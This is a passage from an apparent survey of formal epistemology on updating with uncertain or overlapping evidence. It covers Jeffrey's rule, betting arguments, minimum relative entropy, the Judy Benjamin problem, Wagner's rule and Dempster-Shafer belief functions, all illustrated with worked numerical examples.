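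Isaacs and Russell weigh a person's accuracy when she sees her friend against her accuracy when she sees a stranger. A committed externalist could reject this comparison. Schwarz notes that, on such a view, the right way to update might depend on which of them has come in. She should then be certain that it is her friend when it is, even though the same habit misleads her on other days. This view is consistent, but she cannot use it to decide, before the door opens, which habit to form.

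### When free information does harm

Under Good's theorem, free information never makes a person worse off on average, as calculated from her own prior. This result also depends on how her possible evidence is arranged. Suppose someone offers the observer of the three-position dial a bet that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the hand is at 2. Without looking, she gives this a probability of 1/3 and declines. If she looks and conditionalizes correctly, her credence in 2 rises to 1/2 when the hand is at 1 or 3, and she accepts. When the hand is at 2, her credence stays at 1/3 and she declines. She therefore buys the bet only when it loses, so looking costs her 26⅔ cents on average.

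The economist John Geanakoplos found three conditions that together prevent this kind of harm to a person who conditions on the content of her evidence:

- Her evidence is always true.
- She has positive access to what her evidence includes.
- Her possible evidence is *nested*, which means that if two propositions might each be her total evidence, either they exclude each other or one of them entails the other.

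A partition meets all three conditions, but so do some families of overlapping sets. These conditions ensure that looking cannot make her worse off overall. If a possible piece of evidence contains no stronger one, she has it in every state in which it is true, so the act that is best given this evidence does at least as well across those states as any other single act. If E is a larger piece of evidence and a is the act that is best given E, she chooses a in the states where her total evidence is exactly E. In the other states in E she has one of the stronger pieces of evidence, and there she does at least as well on average as if she had chosen a. Over E as a whole, she therefore does at least as well as with any single act. The largest pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every state, so the same is true over all the states.

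The dial violates two of the conditions. The sets {1,2} and {2,3} overlap, but neither contains the other. Positive access also fails because, when the hand is at 1, her evidence rules out 3 but leaves open that the hand is at 2, where it would not rule out 3.

Positive access is not enough without nesting. In Salow's case of the wall and the bird, a person becomes certain that she is popular if she is, and her credence rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if she is not. She has positive access, but her evidence when the wall is fake only partly overlaps with her evidence when the bird is fake. She would decline a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if she is popular before the inquiry, but accept it afterwards whatever she found, losing 10 cents on average.

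The case of the old friend meets all three conditions, as long as the person in the café conditionalizes without error. Her evidence is either that it is her friend or nothing at all, and the first entails the second. Conditionalization still violates Reflection here, since her expected credence that it is her friend is 3/4 and her prior is 1/2. But looking cannot harm her in any fixed choice between acts. If a bet that it is her friend costs 70 cents and pays $1, she buys the bet only when she sees her friend, and she gains 15 cents on average. This guarantee no longer holds if she can make mistakes. If she wrongly becomes certain that half of the strangers are her friend, she also buys the bet when she sees one of those strangers, and she loses 2½ cents on average.

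## Jeffrey's rule and its own need for a partition

Conditionalization applies when evidence makes some proposition certain, but some experiences make nothing certain. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey imagines a man who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Beforehand, his credences that it is green, blue and violet are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The cloth looks green to him, and his credences become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. He is still not certain what colour it is, and he may be unable to say exactly how it looked.

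*Jeffrey's rule* tells him how to bring his other credences into line. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the cells of a partition, and let w₁, …, wₙ be the new credences, or weights, that his experience gives them. Then for every proposition A

new P(A) = w₁ P(A | E₁) + … + wₙ P(A | Eₙ),

where the conditional probabilities on the right are the old ones. Suppose he thinks that the cloth has a 0.1 probability of being silk if it is green, 0.2 if it is blue and 0.6 if it is violet. Before he looks, his credence in silk is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.33. Afterwards it should be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.15. It falls because violet, the colour that went most often with silk, has become unlikely. If one of the weights is 1, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

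*Rigidity* means that probabilities conditional on each cell stay the same. The man's credence in silk given green, for example, is 0.1 both before and after he looks. Armendt (1980) notes that, by the laws of probability, rigidity is equivalent to Jeffrey's formula. If the conditional probabilities stay the same, we get the formula by dividing A into the parts that lie in each cell and adding up their new probabilities. Conversely, if we apply the formula to "A and E₁", every term except the first is zero, because the cells don't overlap. The new probability of "A and E₁" is therefore w₁ P(A | E₁), and dividing by w₁, the new probability of E₁, gives the old conditional probability. According to *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, the formula is for this reason not really a rule about how to respond to experience. We still have to ask which conditional credences an experience leaves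 unchanged, and which weights it supports.

Both directions of the proof use the partition. Suppose a noisy recording of the friend leaves the listener with credence 0.8 that the roll is at most 4 and 0.7 that it is at least 3. These credences are consistent because both propositions can be true. But if she uses them as weights in the formula, the total probability is 1.5. She could divide both weights by 1.5, but then "at most 4" would get 8/15 + 7/15 × 1/2, or about 0.77, instead of 0.8. Credences in two sets that cover the state space sum to 1 only if their overlap has credence 0.

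She cannot be rigid with respect to both sets either. To preserve her probabilities conditional on "at most 4", she would have to keep faces 1 to 4 equally likely, and to preserve those conditional on "at least 3", she would have to keep faces 3 to 6 equally likely. All six faces would then be equally likely, so she could not change her probabilities.

### Shifts towards overlapping sets

Gallow calls a change in one's credences over the cells of a partition a *Jeffrey shift*. "At most 4" and "5 or 6" form a partition, and so do "at least 3" and "1 or 2". The listener can therefore apply Jeffrey's rule to a shift on either pair, but a problem arises when she might undergo either shift.

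Suppose the friend makes one of his two remarks in the next room and she half hears it through the wall. The sound will raise her credence in one of two propositions, that the roll is at most 4 or that it is at least 3, from 2/3 to 0.9. If the sound favours "at most 4", Jeffrey's rule makes her new credence in {3,4} 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. By symmetry, it is also 0.45 if the sound favours "at least 3". She therefore knows beforehand that her credence in {3,4} will rise from 1/3 to 0.45.

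If a shift gives weight w to a set e that contains the overlap o, the new credence in o is w P(o) / P(e). So if P(o) is positive, any shift that raises the credence in e also raises the credence in o.

Gallow shows that the bookmaker can exploit her with the same trades as before. The bookmaker buys a $1 bet on {3,4} from her for 33⅓ cents and sells it back for 45 cents after she hears the sound, so she loses 11⅔ cents on every roll. If she heard the remark clearly and naively conditioned on it, she would lose 16⅔ cents. She would lose less if the sounds were less informative, but she would still be certain to lose.

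Arguments about bets can also support Jeffrey's rule. In one that Gallow takes from Brian Skyrms, a person's credences shift on a partition, and the person later learns which cell is true. Suppose the man who sees the cloth by candlelight will see its colour by daylight the next morning. His credence in silk given violet starts at 0.6, but some possible glimpse by candlelight would lower it to 0.5. Before he sees the cloth, the bookmaker sells him a bet for 60 cents that returns $1 if the cloth is silk, and promises a refund if it is not violet. If he has that glimpse and daylight then shows that the cloth is violet, his credence in silk is 0.5, and the bookmaker buys the bet back for 50 cents, so he loses 10 cents. If his glimpse leaves his conditional credence at 0.6, the bookmaker buys the bet back for 60 cents. He can therefore lose money but never gain any. If a glimpse would raise his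 conditional credence instead, the bookmaker reverses the trades. Skyrms also proved that someone who follows Jeffrey's rule is safe in this setting.

The argument assumes that every possible shift is on the partition that daylight will settle. Gallow adds that it does not apply to a man who never sees the cloth by daylight, unless we also assume that a rule is wrong even for him if it would have exposed him to a loss had he done so. Armendt gives a betting argument that needs no second stage, but Gallow points out that it requires the person to have credences about which shift he will undergo.

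A single partition also makes it easy to satisfy Reflection. If the expected weight of each cell equals its prior probability, the expected new credence in A equals the old one, as it does for conditionalization. When different shifts use different partitions, we can't average the weights cell by cell.

Gallow strengthens his argument about the three visitors, Colour, Shape and Mixed, by making their evidence uncertain. They now get only a quick glimpse of the object in dim light or a brief touch in the dark, which makes them more confident of its colour or shape but not certain. All three will eventually learn both its colour and its shape. By Skyrms's argument, Colour and Shape must follow Jeffrey's rule. The rest of the argument is unchanged. If Mixed, who will shift towards either "green" or "sphere", responds as they do, the bookmaker can exploit her.

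An internalist about evidence might advise Mixed to condition on the fact that she underwent this particular shift. Gallow replies that this would remove the reason for having Jeffrey's rule, which was meant for people whose experience gives them no such proposition to condition on. He concludes that the betting arguments for both conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule fail, even if the propositions one might learn for certain always form a partition.

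This is a good reply to the internalist, but the listener at the wall has another option. Her friend made exactly one of two possible remarks, so the remarks form a partition to which she can apply Jeffrey's rule. Suppose he tosses a fair coin to choose his remark if he rolls a 3 or a 4, and the sound leaves her 85 per cent confident that he said "at most 4". Her credence in {3,4} is 1/3 given either remark, so it stays at 1/3. Her credence that the roll is at most 4 is 0.85 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.9, as before.

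| Partition to which she applies Jeffrey's rule | {1,2} | {3,4} | {5,6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the roll is at most 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Which remark he made | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two partitions lead to the same credence in "at most 4" but divide it differently between {1,2} and {3,4}.

### When the rule gives the right answer

Grünwald and Halpern ask when Jeffrey's rule, applied in a state space that leaves out the observation, agrees with conditioning on the observation in a larger space. Let C be an observation, such as a glimpse or sound, that supports the weights w₁, …, wₙ. They assume that C is *accurate*, meaning that the probability of each cell given C equals its weight. They prove that Jeffrey's rule gives the correct credences within a cell if and only if C is equally probable in all of the cell's states that have positive prior probability. This condition generalizes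 CAR.

The proof follows the one for ordinary CAR within each cell, except that accuracy makes the new probabilities of the states in a cell sum to the cell's weight instead of 1. It also follows that the probability of C in each cell is proportional to the cell's new credence divided by its old one.

The glimpse of the cloth can have different probabilities for different colours. Dividing the new credences by the old ones gives 7/3 for green, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet, so the cloth must be 2.8 times as likely to look this way if it is green as if it is blue, and almost 19 times as likely as if it is violet. But green silk and green cotton must be equally likely to look this way. If the sheen of silk made this appearance half as likely for green silk as for green cotton, the man's credence in silk given green should fall from 0.1 to about 0.05. Grünwald and Halpern point out that this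 condition is more stringent than ordinary CAR. Jeffrey's rule requires the report to be equally probable throughout each cell, rather than only throughout the one set being conditioned on.

The sound through the wall doesn't meet the condition. If the friend tosses a coin on a 3 or a 4, the sound that favours "at most 4" has probabilities in the ratio 17:10:3 on a 1, a 3 and a 5, so it is not equally probable on all the faces up to 4.

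No other habit of the friend's would help if there are only two possible sounds, one for each remark. Suppose the sound that favours "at most 4" has probability g given each of the faces 1 to 4. The other sound then has probability 1 − g given a 3 or a 4. Jeffrey's rule is right after the other sound too only if that sound is equally probable given each of the faces 3 to 6, so it must also have probability 1 − g given a 5 or a 6. Then the sound that favours "at most 4" has probability g given every face and is no evidence about the roll. If the sounds are informative, Jeffrey's rule must give wrong credences after at least one of them.

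Generalized CAR can hold if every observation concerns the same partition, and Grünwald and Halpern describe a special mechanism that guarantees it. The mechanism selects an observation at random, then a cell with the probabilities that the observation assigns, then a state within the cell with probabilities that don't depend on the observation. For example, suppose a draper has two bins of cloth. He chooses the first bin one time in five, and it holds 70 per cent green cloth, 25 per cent blue and 5 per cent violet. He chooses the second bin the rest of the time, and it holds 20 per cent green, 31.25 per cent blue and 48.75 per cent violet. For each colour, the proportion of silk is the same in both bins. If he draws a cloth at random from the chosen bin and tells a customer which bin it came from, she can start from credences of 0.30 in green, 0.30 in blue and 0.40 in violet, and apply Jeffrey's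 rule.

In perception the order is different, because the cloth has its colour and material before anyone looks at it. The rule can still be correct, but only if the material does not affect how a cloth of a given colour looks.

### Where the weights come from

Jeffrey's rule does not specify which partition to use or what weights to give its cells. Philosophers call this the *input problem*. An experience cannot determine the weights by itself, because the new credence that the cloth is green should depend on the old one. In 1978 Hartry Field proposed that an experience instead determines the factors by which the odds between cells change. For instance, the glimpse by candlelight multiplies the odds of green against blue by 2.8.

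Daniel Garber objected that, on Field's proposal, an identical second glimpse would multiply the odds again. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives a version of his example in which a glimpse raises someone's credence in green from 0.2 to 0.4. Looking again would raise it to 0.64, although a second look in the same dim light should hardly matter. The listener has the same problem with half-heard remarks. Replaying a recording of one remark gives her no new evidence about the die, but another remark does if her friend has tossed his coin again.

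The order of two experiences can matter too. Suppose the listener half hears two remarks about the same roll, each of which would have the effect described above if she heard it alone. If she responds to each sound by setting her credence in the set it favours to 0.9, her final credences depend on which she hears last. Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that, under weak conditions, two Jeffrey shifts on different partitions give the same result in either order if and only if each multiplies the odds by the same factors whichever comes first. Here each sound alone multiplies the odds of the set it favours by 4.5, from 2:1 to 9:1.

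| How she responds to the two sounds | {1,2} | {3,4} | {5,6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets "at most 4" to 0.9, then "at least 3" to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Sets "at least 3" to 0.9, then "at most 4" to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Multiplies the odds of each by 4.5, in either order | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Conditions on both sounds, if he tosses the coin afresh | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Using fixed factors makes the order irrelevant, but her credence in the overlap is still much too high. A factor that applies to "at most 4" as a whole multiplies her credences in a 1 and a 3 by the same amount, although the sound is 1.7 times as probable on a 1 as on a 3.

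Jeffrey made a mistake about successive updates. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, traces it to his use of *relevance quotients*, the ratios of new to old probabilities, and reports that Jeffrey found the remedy but never discussed it in print. The die example shows one problem with reusing these ratios on another occasion. Heard alone, the sound that favours "at least 3" multiplies the listener's credence in that set by 1.35 and her credence in {1,2} by 0.3. If she applied these ratios after the other sound had changed her credences to 0.55 and 0.45, she would get about 0.74 and 0.14, which do not sum to 1.

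Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that rigidity prevents people from responding properly to new information about their circumstances. In Gallow's version, a coin toss has decided whether a cube is red or green, and a die roll has decided whether the lighting is normal or a trick that can make the cube appear any colour. Suppose an observer has a credence of 0.9 in normal lighting, and seeing a cube that looks red raises her credence in "red" from 0.5 to 0.95. If she applies Jeffrey's rule to "red" and "green", the colour and the lighting remain independent. When she later notices the trick light, her credence in "red" stays at 0.95, although she no longer has a good reason for it.

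*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* attributes the problem to the choice of partition, because the experience changes the probability of trick lighting given each colour. To check this, we can use the four combinations of colour and lighting as cells. Suppose the cube looks its true colour in normal light but looks red half the time under the trick light, whatever its colour. After she sees a cube that looks red, her credence should be 0.90 in a red cube in normal light and 0.05 in each colour under the trick light. Her credence in "red" is again 0.95, but now it falls to 0.5 if she notices the trick light.

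The listener at the wall makes the same kind of mistake if she considers only whether the roll is at most 4. The sound also favours {1,2} over {3,4}, which her partition is too coarse to reflect. But a finer partition makes Jeffrey's rule harder to use. If the cells must describe the lighting, the state of one's eyes and whether one is dreaming, a suitable partition may be as hard to find as the certain observation that Jeffrey wanted to do without.

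### Splitting the sets into atoms

For the die, a natural finer partition consists of the atoms {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Armendt constructs a partition in the same way from a list of propositions, by forming every conjunction that contains each proposition or its negation and dropping those with probability zero.

Suppose again that the noisy recording leaves the listener with credence 0.8 in "at most 4" and 0.7 in "at least 3". The two sets cover the state space, so her credence in their overlap, {3,4}, must be 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. That leaves 0.3 for {1,2} and 0.2 for {5,6}. These three sets form a partition and their weights sum to 1, so Jeffrey's rule applies. It gives 0.15 to each of the faces 1 and 2, 0.25 to each of 3 and 4, and 0.10 to each of 5 and 6. Her credence that the roll is 4 or more falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

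Rigidity is also easier to justify for the atoms. It now requires only that the sound be as probable on a 3 as on a 4, and equally probable on the rolls within each of the other two atoms. This holds if the friend's choice of remark depends only on which remarks are true, but not if he says "at most 4" on every 3 and "at least 3" on every 4.

If every possible shift is on the atoms, Skyrms's argument supports Jeffrey's rule, and Reflection holds as long as the expected weights match the prior. Splitting the sets into atoms therefore gives the listener a suitable partition, but she may still need to know the selection mechanism to weight the atoms. If a sound leaves her 90 per cent confident that the roll is at most 4, she still has to divide that 0.9 between {1,2} and {3,4}. She should give them 0.57 and 0.33 respectively if her friend tosses a coin when he has a choice, but 0.45 each if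 he says "at most 4" whenever he can.

Even credences in both sets may not determine the weights. Suppose the recording leaves her with credence 0.8 that the roll is in {1,2,3} and 0.7 that it is in {3,4,5}. These sets don't cover the state space, because neither contains 6. If her credence in a 3 is x, her credences in the other atoms are 0.8 − x for {1,2}, 0.7 − x for {4,5} and x − 0.5 for {6}. None of these can be negative, so x can be anything from 0.5, where she rules out a 6, to 0.7, where she rules out a 4 or a 5.

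With three or more sets, the weights may be undetermined even if the sets cover the state space. Three sets can divide it into seven atoms, but their credences and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 provide only four equations. The listener cannot apply Jeffrey's rule until she has chosen a weight for every atom, which requires a further principle, such as staying as close as possible to her prior.

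## Assigning probabilities to overlapping sets

After hearing the sound through the wall, the listener was 90 per cent confident that the roll was at most 4, and 85 per cent confident that her friend had said it was. We can call 0.90 the *containment weight* of the set {1,2,3,4}, the probability that the set contains the actual state, and 0.85 its *report weight*, the probability that the set is what was reported. Her containment weights for his two possible remarks are 0.90 and 0.43, which sum to more than 1 because a roll of 3 or 4 belongs to both sets. Her report weights are 0.85 and 0.15, which must sum to 1 because he made exactly one remark. Writers on updating often leave it unclear which kind of weight they mean, and a rule designed for one kind can give wrong results when applied to the other.

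### Staying as close as possible to the prior

When containment weights leave the probabilities of the atoms open, *minimum relative entropy* updating offers a way to settle them: among all the distributions that have the required weights, choose the one closest to the prior. The measure of closeness is the *relative entropy* of the new distribution Q with respect to the prior P,

D(Q, P) = the sum over all states s of Q(s) log₂ (Q(s) / P(s)),

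where a state with Q(s) = 0 adds nothing. This is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping Q and P usually changes its value. If the prior is uniform, the method selects the most evenly spread distribution that meets the constraints, and people then call it *maximum entropy*.

On a partition, the method reduces to Jeffrey's rule. If the cells E₁, …, Eₙ must have the weights w₁, …, wₙ, the relative entropy is the sum of two parts. One part compares each weight with the old probability of its cell, and the choice of Q cannot affect it. The other part is

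w₁ D(Q(· | E₁), P(· | E₁)) + … + wₙ D(Q(· | Eₙ), P(· | Eₙ)),

which is zero, its lowest value, when the probabilities conditional on each cell stay as they were. That is rigidity, and Jeffrey's formula follows from it.

Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled pack. Let U₁ be the red suits, hearts and diamonds, and let U₂ be the major suits, hearts and spades. The four suits are the atoms, each with probability 1/4. Some evidence then gives a player credence 0.8 that the card is red and 0.7 that its suit is major. Her credence in hearts could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

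The closest distribution always comes from multiplying the prior probability of every state in U₁ by one factor and of every state in U₂ by another, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. States in the overlap get both factors. Here the factors are 4 and 7/3, so hearts, diamonds, spades and clubs are in the ratio 28:12:7:3 and have probabilities 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. The relative entropy is 0.40, compared with 0.51 if hearts had probability 0.5 and 0.84 if it had 0.7. Colour and rank of suit were independent before the evidence, and the method keeps them independent, so hearts has probability 0.8 × 0.7.

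In the earlier die example, credences of 0.8 in {1,2,3} and 0.7 in {3,4,5} left the probability of a 3 anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. Minimizing relative entropy gives 0.52.

This procedure gives a definite answer, but the evidence may not support it. Suppose the player knew she would get one of two pieces of evidence. One would lead to weights of 0.8 for red and 0.7 for major, and the other to weights of 0.2 and 0.3. If the weights are accurate, the two pieces of evidence must be equally likely, since her credence in red has to average 0.5.

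| Weights for red and major | Hearts | Diamonds | Spades | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The prior is 0.25 for each suit, so these posteriors violate Reflection. Only one pair of posteriors with these weights averages to the prior. It gives hearts 0.5 after the first piece of evidence and 0 after the second, and clubs 0 after the first and 0.5 after the second.

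Grünwald and Halpern prove in their Theorem 5.3 that this failure is typical. The theorem concerns two overlapping sets, neither of which contains the other, that together leave some states out. A person will make one of two observations, each of which gives both sets accurate weights strictly between 0 and 1. Every state has positive prior probability, and each observation has some chance of occurring. Minimum relative entropy then agrees with conditioning on the observation in both cases only if both observations are *Jeffrey-like*. An observation is Jeffrey-like if updating on the weight of one set alone gives the other set its required weight.

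Weights of 0.8 for red and 0.5 for major are Jeffrey-like, because raising the credence in red to 0.8 by Jeffrey's rule leaves the credence in major at 0.5. If the alternative weights are 0.2 and 0.5, the credence in hearts becomes either 0.4 or 0.1, and these average to the prior of 0.25, as they should. But for any given prior, Jeffrey-like pairs are a vanishingly small share of all possible pairs of weights, so a person would need luck or a special set-up to meet only these.

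### Judy Benjamin

A constraint can also fix the value of a conditional probability, as in van Fraassen's example of Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier. Red and Blue territory each contain a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she initially considers the four areas equally likely. She then receives a message that if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. This seems irrelevant to whether she is in Red or Blue, yet minimizing relative entropy raises her credence in Blue from 0.5 to about 0.533.

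Let r be her new credence in Red. Changing an even split within Red to a split of 3 to 1 adds r × 0.189 to the relative entropy. Moving some credence from Red to Blue makes this term smaller, but departing from even odds on Red and Blue adds to the relative entropy. For small moves the decrease is greater than the increase, and the total is smallest when r is about 0.467.

As Grünwald and Halpern note, the probability of Blue rises in this way whatever odds headquarters reports, unless they are even. So if Judy expects a message of this form, she can foresee that she will become more confident of Blue. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, considers the limiting case in which the message says that if she is in Red, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. That message excludes one quadrant, so minimum relative entropy reduces to naive conditioning, which raises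 the probability of Blue to 2/3. If headquarters might instead have excluded the other Red quadrant, the contents of the two messages overlap in Blue, and the problem is the same as in the example of the friend and his die.

One defence of the figure 0.533 appeals to long sequences. Suppose 60 soldiers are each dropped in a random quadrant, and count only the sequences in which exactly three quarters of those in Red are in the Headquarters Company area. There are 1.8 times as many such sequences with 32 soldiers in Blue and 28 in Red as with the numbers reversed. The fixed split in Red allows fewer arrangements than the free choice of quadrant in Blue, so more of the sequences have fewer soldiers in Red than in Blue. As the number of soldiers grows, the share in Blue approaches 0.533 in almost all of these sequences. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended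 Space*, traces this way of enlarging the space to Skyrms and credits Anubav Vasudevan with using it to justify the entropy answer to Judy's problem.

In Yu's main example, someone knows only that a die has six faces and gives each face a probability of 1/6. She then learns that the expected value of a roll is 5. Maximum entropy gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of about 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.48. We get the same figures by treating all long sequences of rolls as equally likely and conditioning on an average close to 5.

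Her credence in {3,4} has fallen from 1/3 to 0.21. Maximum entropy would have lowered it for any expected value except 3.5. She can therefore follow the method and satisfy Reflection only if she was practically certain that she would learn the value 3.5. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved this in 1971, and Teddy Seidenfeld later used their theorem against Skyrms.

Yu replies that probability 1 in an infinite space is not absolute certainty, since sequences with other averages remain possible and she can still condition on them. Yu also argues that any rule for such evidence, combined with a prior over the faces, restricts how probable each piece of evidence can be, so the theorem is either harmless or an objection to every way of enlarging the space.

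The second reply is right that there will always be some restriction, but some restrictions are more reasonable than others. Requiring near certainty that one will learn nothing new is less reasonable than requiring particular probabilities for what one will learn. The first reply also concedes a lot, because someone who considers all long sequences equally likely is in effect sure that the die is fair, and would regard an average of 5 as an extraordinary fluke. This does not describe someone who knows nothing about the die. It would suit someone who knows that the die is fair and learns the average of a particular run of rolls, and Grünwald and Halpern agree that in cases like this, with many rolls, the method comes close to the right answer.

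The rival answer leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern argue in *Probability Update* that ordinary conditioning can solve the problem in a larger space that includes what headquarters might say. Suppose, for example, that headquarters reports odds of either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. If Judy is in Red, it sends "3 to 1" with probability 3/4 when she is in the Headquarters Company area and 1/4 when she is in the Second Company area. If she is in Blue, it is equally likely to send either message. Both messages are then accurate, and her credence in Blue stays at 1/2 whichever she hears.

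A different mechanism could make 0.533 correct after one message, but no mechanism can make her credence in Blue rise after both. For example, if headquarters sends "3 to 1" on 57 per cent of the occasions when she is in Blue, her credence in Blue should rise to 0.533 after that message and fall to 0.462 after the other.

Jeffrey's rule also gives the rival answer if the cells are the two Red quadrants and Blue, with weights of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* that the rule can handle the case. But the weight of 1/2 on Blue is an extra judgement that the message does not supply. *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2022) argues more cautiously that messages like Judy's generally make a whole family of posteriors rational instead of a single one. This fits the example with two messages. If Judy has no idea how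 often headquarters says "3 to 1" when she is in Blue, her credence in Blue after hearing it could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The case for 1/2 is good if she has reason to think the message is independent of the territory's colour, but weak if she just hasn't thought about how the message arose.

### Wagner's rule for uncertain reports

Report weights suit a different rule, which Wagner (1992) developed in *Generalized probability kinematics* from the statistician Arthur Dempster's work on *multivalued mappings*. Such a mapping assigns to each possible message the set of states compatible with it. If a person has a probability for each message, the weight m(E) of a set E is the total probability of the messages mapped to E. The sets may overlap, but the weights sum to 1 because exactly one message is the true one.

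Wagner's rule is that for every proposition A,

new P(A) = the sum over all E of m(E) P(A | E),

where the conditional probabilities are the old ones. If the sets are disjoint, this is Jeffrey's rule.

In Wagner's example, a linguist meets a man from a country whose people are Catholic or Protestant and come from the north or the south. He says something she does not hear clearly. It may have been a Catholic piety (probability 0.4), an insult to Protestants (0.3), a southern regionalism (0.2), or slang used throughout the country (0.1). Either of the first two would show that he is Catholic, so "Catholic" has weight 0.7. "Southerner" has weight 0.2, and the whole state space has weight 0.1.

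| | Catholic northerner | Catholic southerner | Protestant northerner | Protestant southerner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Given "Catholic" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Given "southerner" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wagner's rule | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The last row is 0.7 times the row for "Catholic", plus 0.2 times the row for "southerner", plus 0.1 times the prior. Her credence that he is a northerner falls from 0.60 to 0.34.

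*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Wagner 2013) states the assumption behind the formula. The linguist must judge that learning that the message's content was E would only exclude the states outside E, and that the probabilities of the states inside E would keep their old proportions. Given this judgement, Wagner's formula is the only acceptable revision. Without the judgement, a range of distributions remains open, because the weights require only that each proposition A has a probability of at least the total weight of the sets inside A.

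The judgement amounts to CAR for each phrase. Catholic and Protestant southerners must be equally likely to use the southern regionalism, and all four kinds of people must be equally likely to use the slang. If southern Protestants use the regionalism less often than southern Catholics, the row for "southerner" and the result are both wrong.

CAR fails in the die example, and the formula fails with it. Suppose the listener gives weight 1/2 to each of her friend's two possible remarks. Wagner's rule gives {3,4} a probability of

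1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2,

although the prior is 1/3. If he chooses by tossing a coin on a 3 or a 4, these are the weights she had before he spoke, so she has revised her credence without any evidence. On a partition this cannot happen, because weights that match the prior probabilities of the cells give back the prior. Changing the weights does not help here either. As long as they sum to 1, {3,4} gets 1/2, even for the listener at the wall, whose credence should stay at 1/3.

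Wagner's formula can return the prior even when the sets overlap. If the friend can also say "neither 3 nor 4" and tosses a coin to choose between the two true remarks, the formula, with weight 1/3 on each remark, returns the prior of 1/3. This suggests that anyone who wants to use the rule can test it by entering the probabilities that the reports had before any evidence arrived. If the formula does not return her prior, she cannot keep the old conditional probabilities for every report.

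Wagner also uses the formula to argue against minimum relative entropy. Under his weights, the linguist's probability must be at least 0.7 for "Catholic", at least 0.2 for "southerner" and at least 0.9 for "Catholic or southerner". The distribution closest to her prior that meets these bounds gives the four kinds of people probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.15, in the order of the table. The probability that the man is Catholic is then 0.75, compared with 0.90 under Wagner's rule. Wagner concludes that the agreement between minimum relative entropy and Jeffrey's rule on partitions is a fluke.

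The disagreement disappears if we apply minimum relative entropy to pairs of a phrase and a kind of person. The phrases form a partition of these pairs, so the method reduces to Jeffrey's rule. If the kinds of people who might say each phrase keep their prior proportions given that phrase, the result is exactly Wagner's. The distribution with 0.75 for "Catholic" comes from converting the weights into lower bounds first, which discards what the linguist thinks about the phrases. Using pairs answers Wagner's charge of inconsistency, but only for someone willing to assign prior probabilities to them. It also doesn't independently support his rule, since it relies on the same assumption about proportions.

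### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

The linguist's weights can also be used without a prior that divides them among the states. In the theory of evidence that Dempster began and Shafer developed, a *mass function* distributes a total of 1 over non-empty sets, which may overlap. The *belief* in a set A, Bel(A), is the total mass of the sets contained in A. A function Bel that arises from some mass function in this way is a *belief function*. The *plausibility* of A, Pl(A), is the total mass of the sets that share at least one state with A.

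In the linguist's case, "Catholic" has belief 0.7, and its plausibility is 1 because all three sets contain some Catholics. "Protestant" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3. The evidence for "Catholic" does not distinguish north from south, so the theory leaves its mass of 0.7 undivided. If all the mass is on single states, belief and plausibility are equal, and both are ordinary probabilities.

*Dempster's rule of combination* merges two mass functions from independent sources. It multiplies the mass of each set in one by the mass of each set in the other, and gives the product to their intersection. Where the intersection is empty, it discards the product, and it rescales what is left so that the masses sum to 1:

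m(C) = (sum of m₁(A) m₂(B) over all pairs with A ∩ B = C) / (sum of m₁(A) m₂(B) over all pairs with A ∩ B not empty).

Dempster's rule differs from Jeffrey's rule even on a partition. For a fair die, the prior probabilities of "at most 4" and "5 or 6" are 2/3 and 1/3. If the evidence assigns them these same masses, Jeffrey's rule leaves the prior unchanged. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass by the matching prior probability, giving 4/9 and 1/9, and after rescaling "at most 4" has probability 0.8. Dempster's rule treats the masses as new evidence to combine with the prior, whereas Jeffrey's rule treats them as the final probabilities. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, object to using Dempster's rule for updating because it treats the two sources alike, although new information and prior knowledge play different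 roles when someone revises an opinion.

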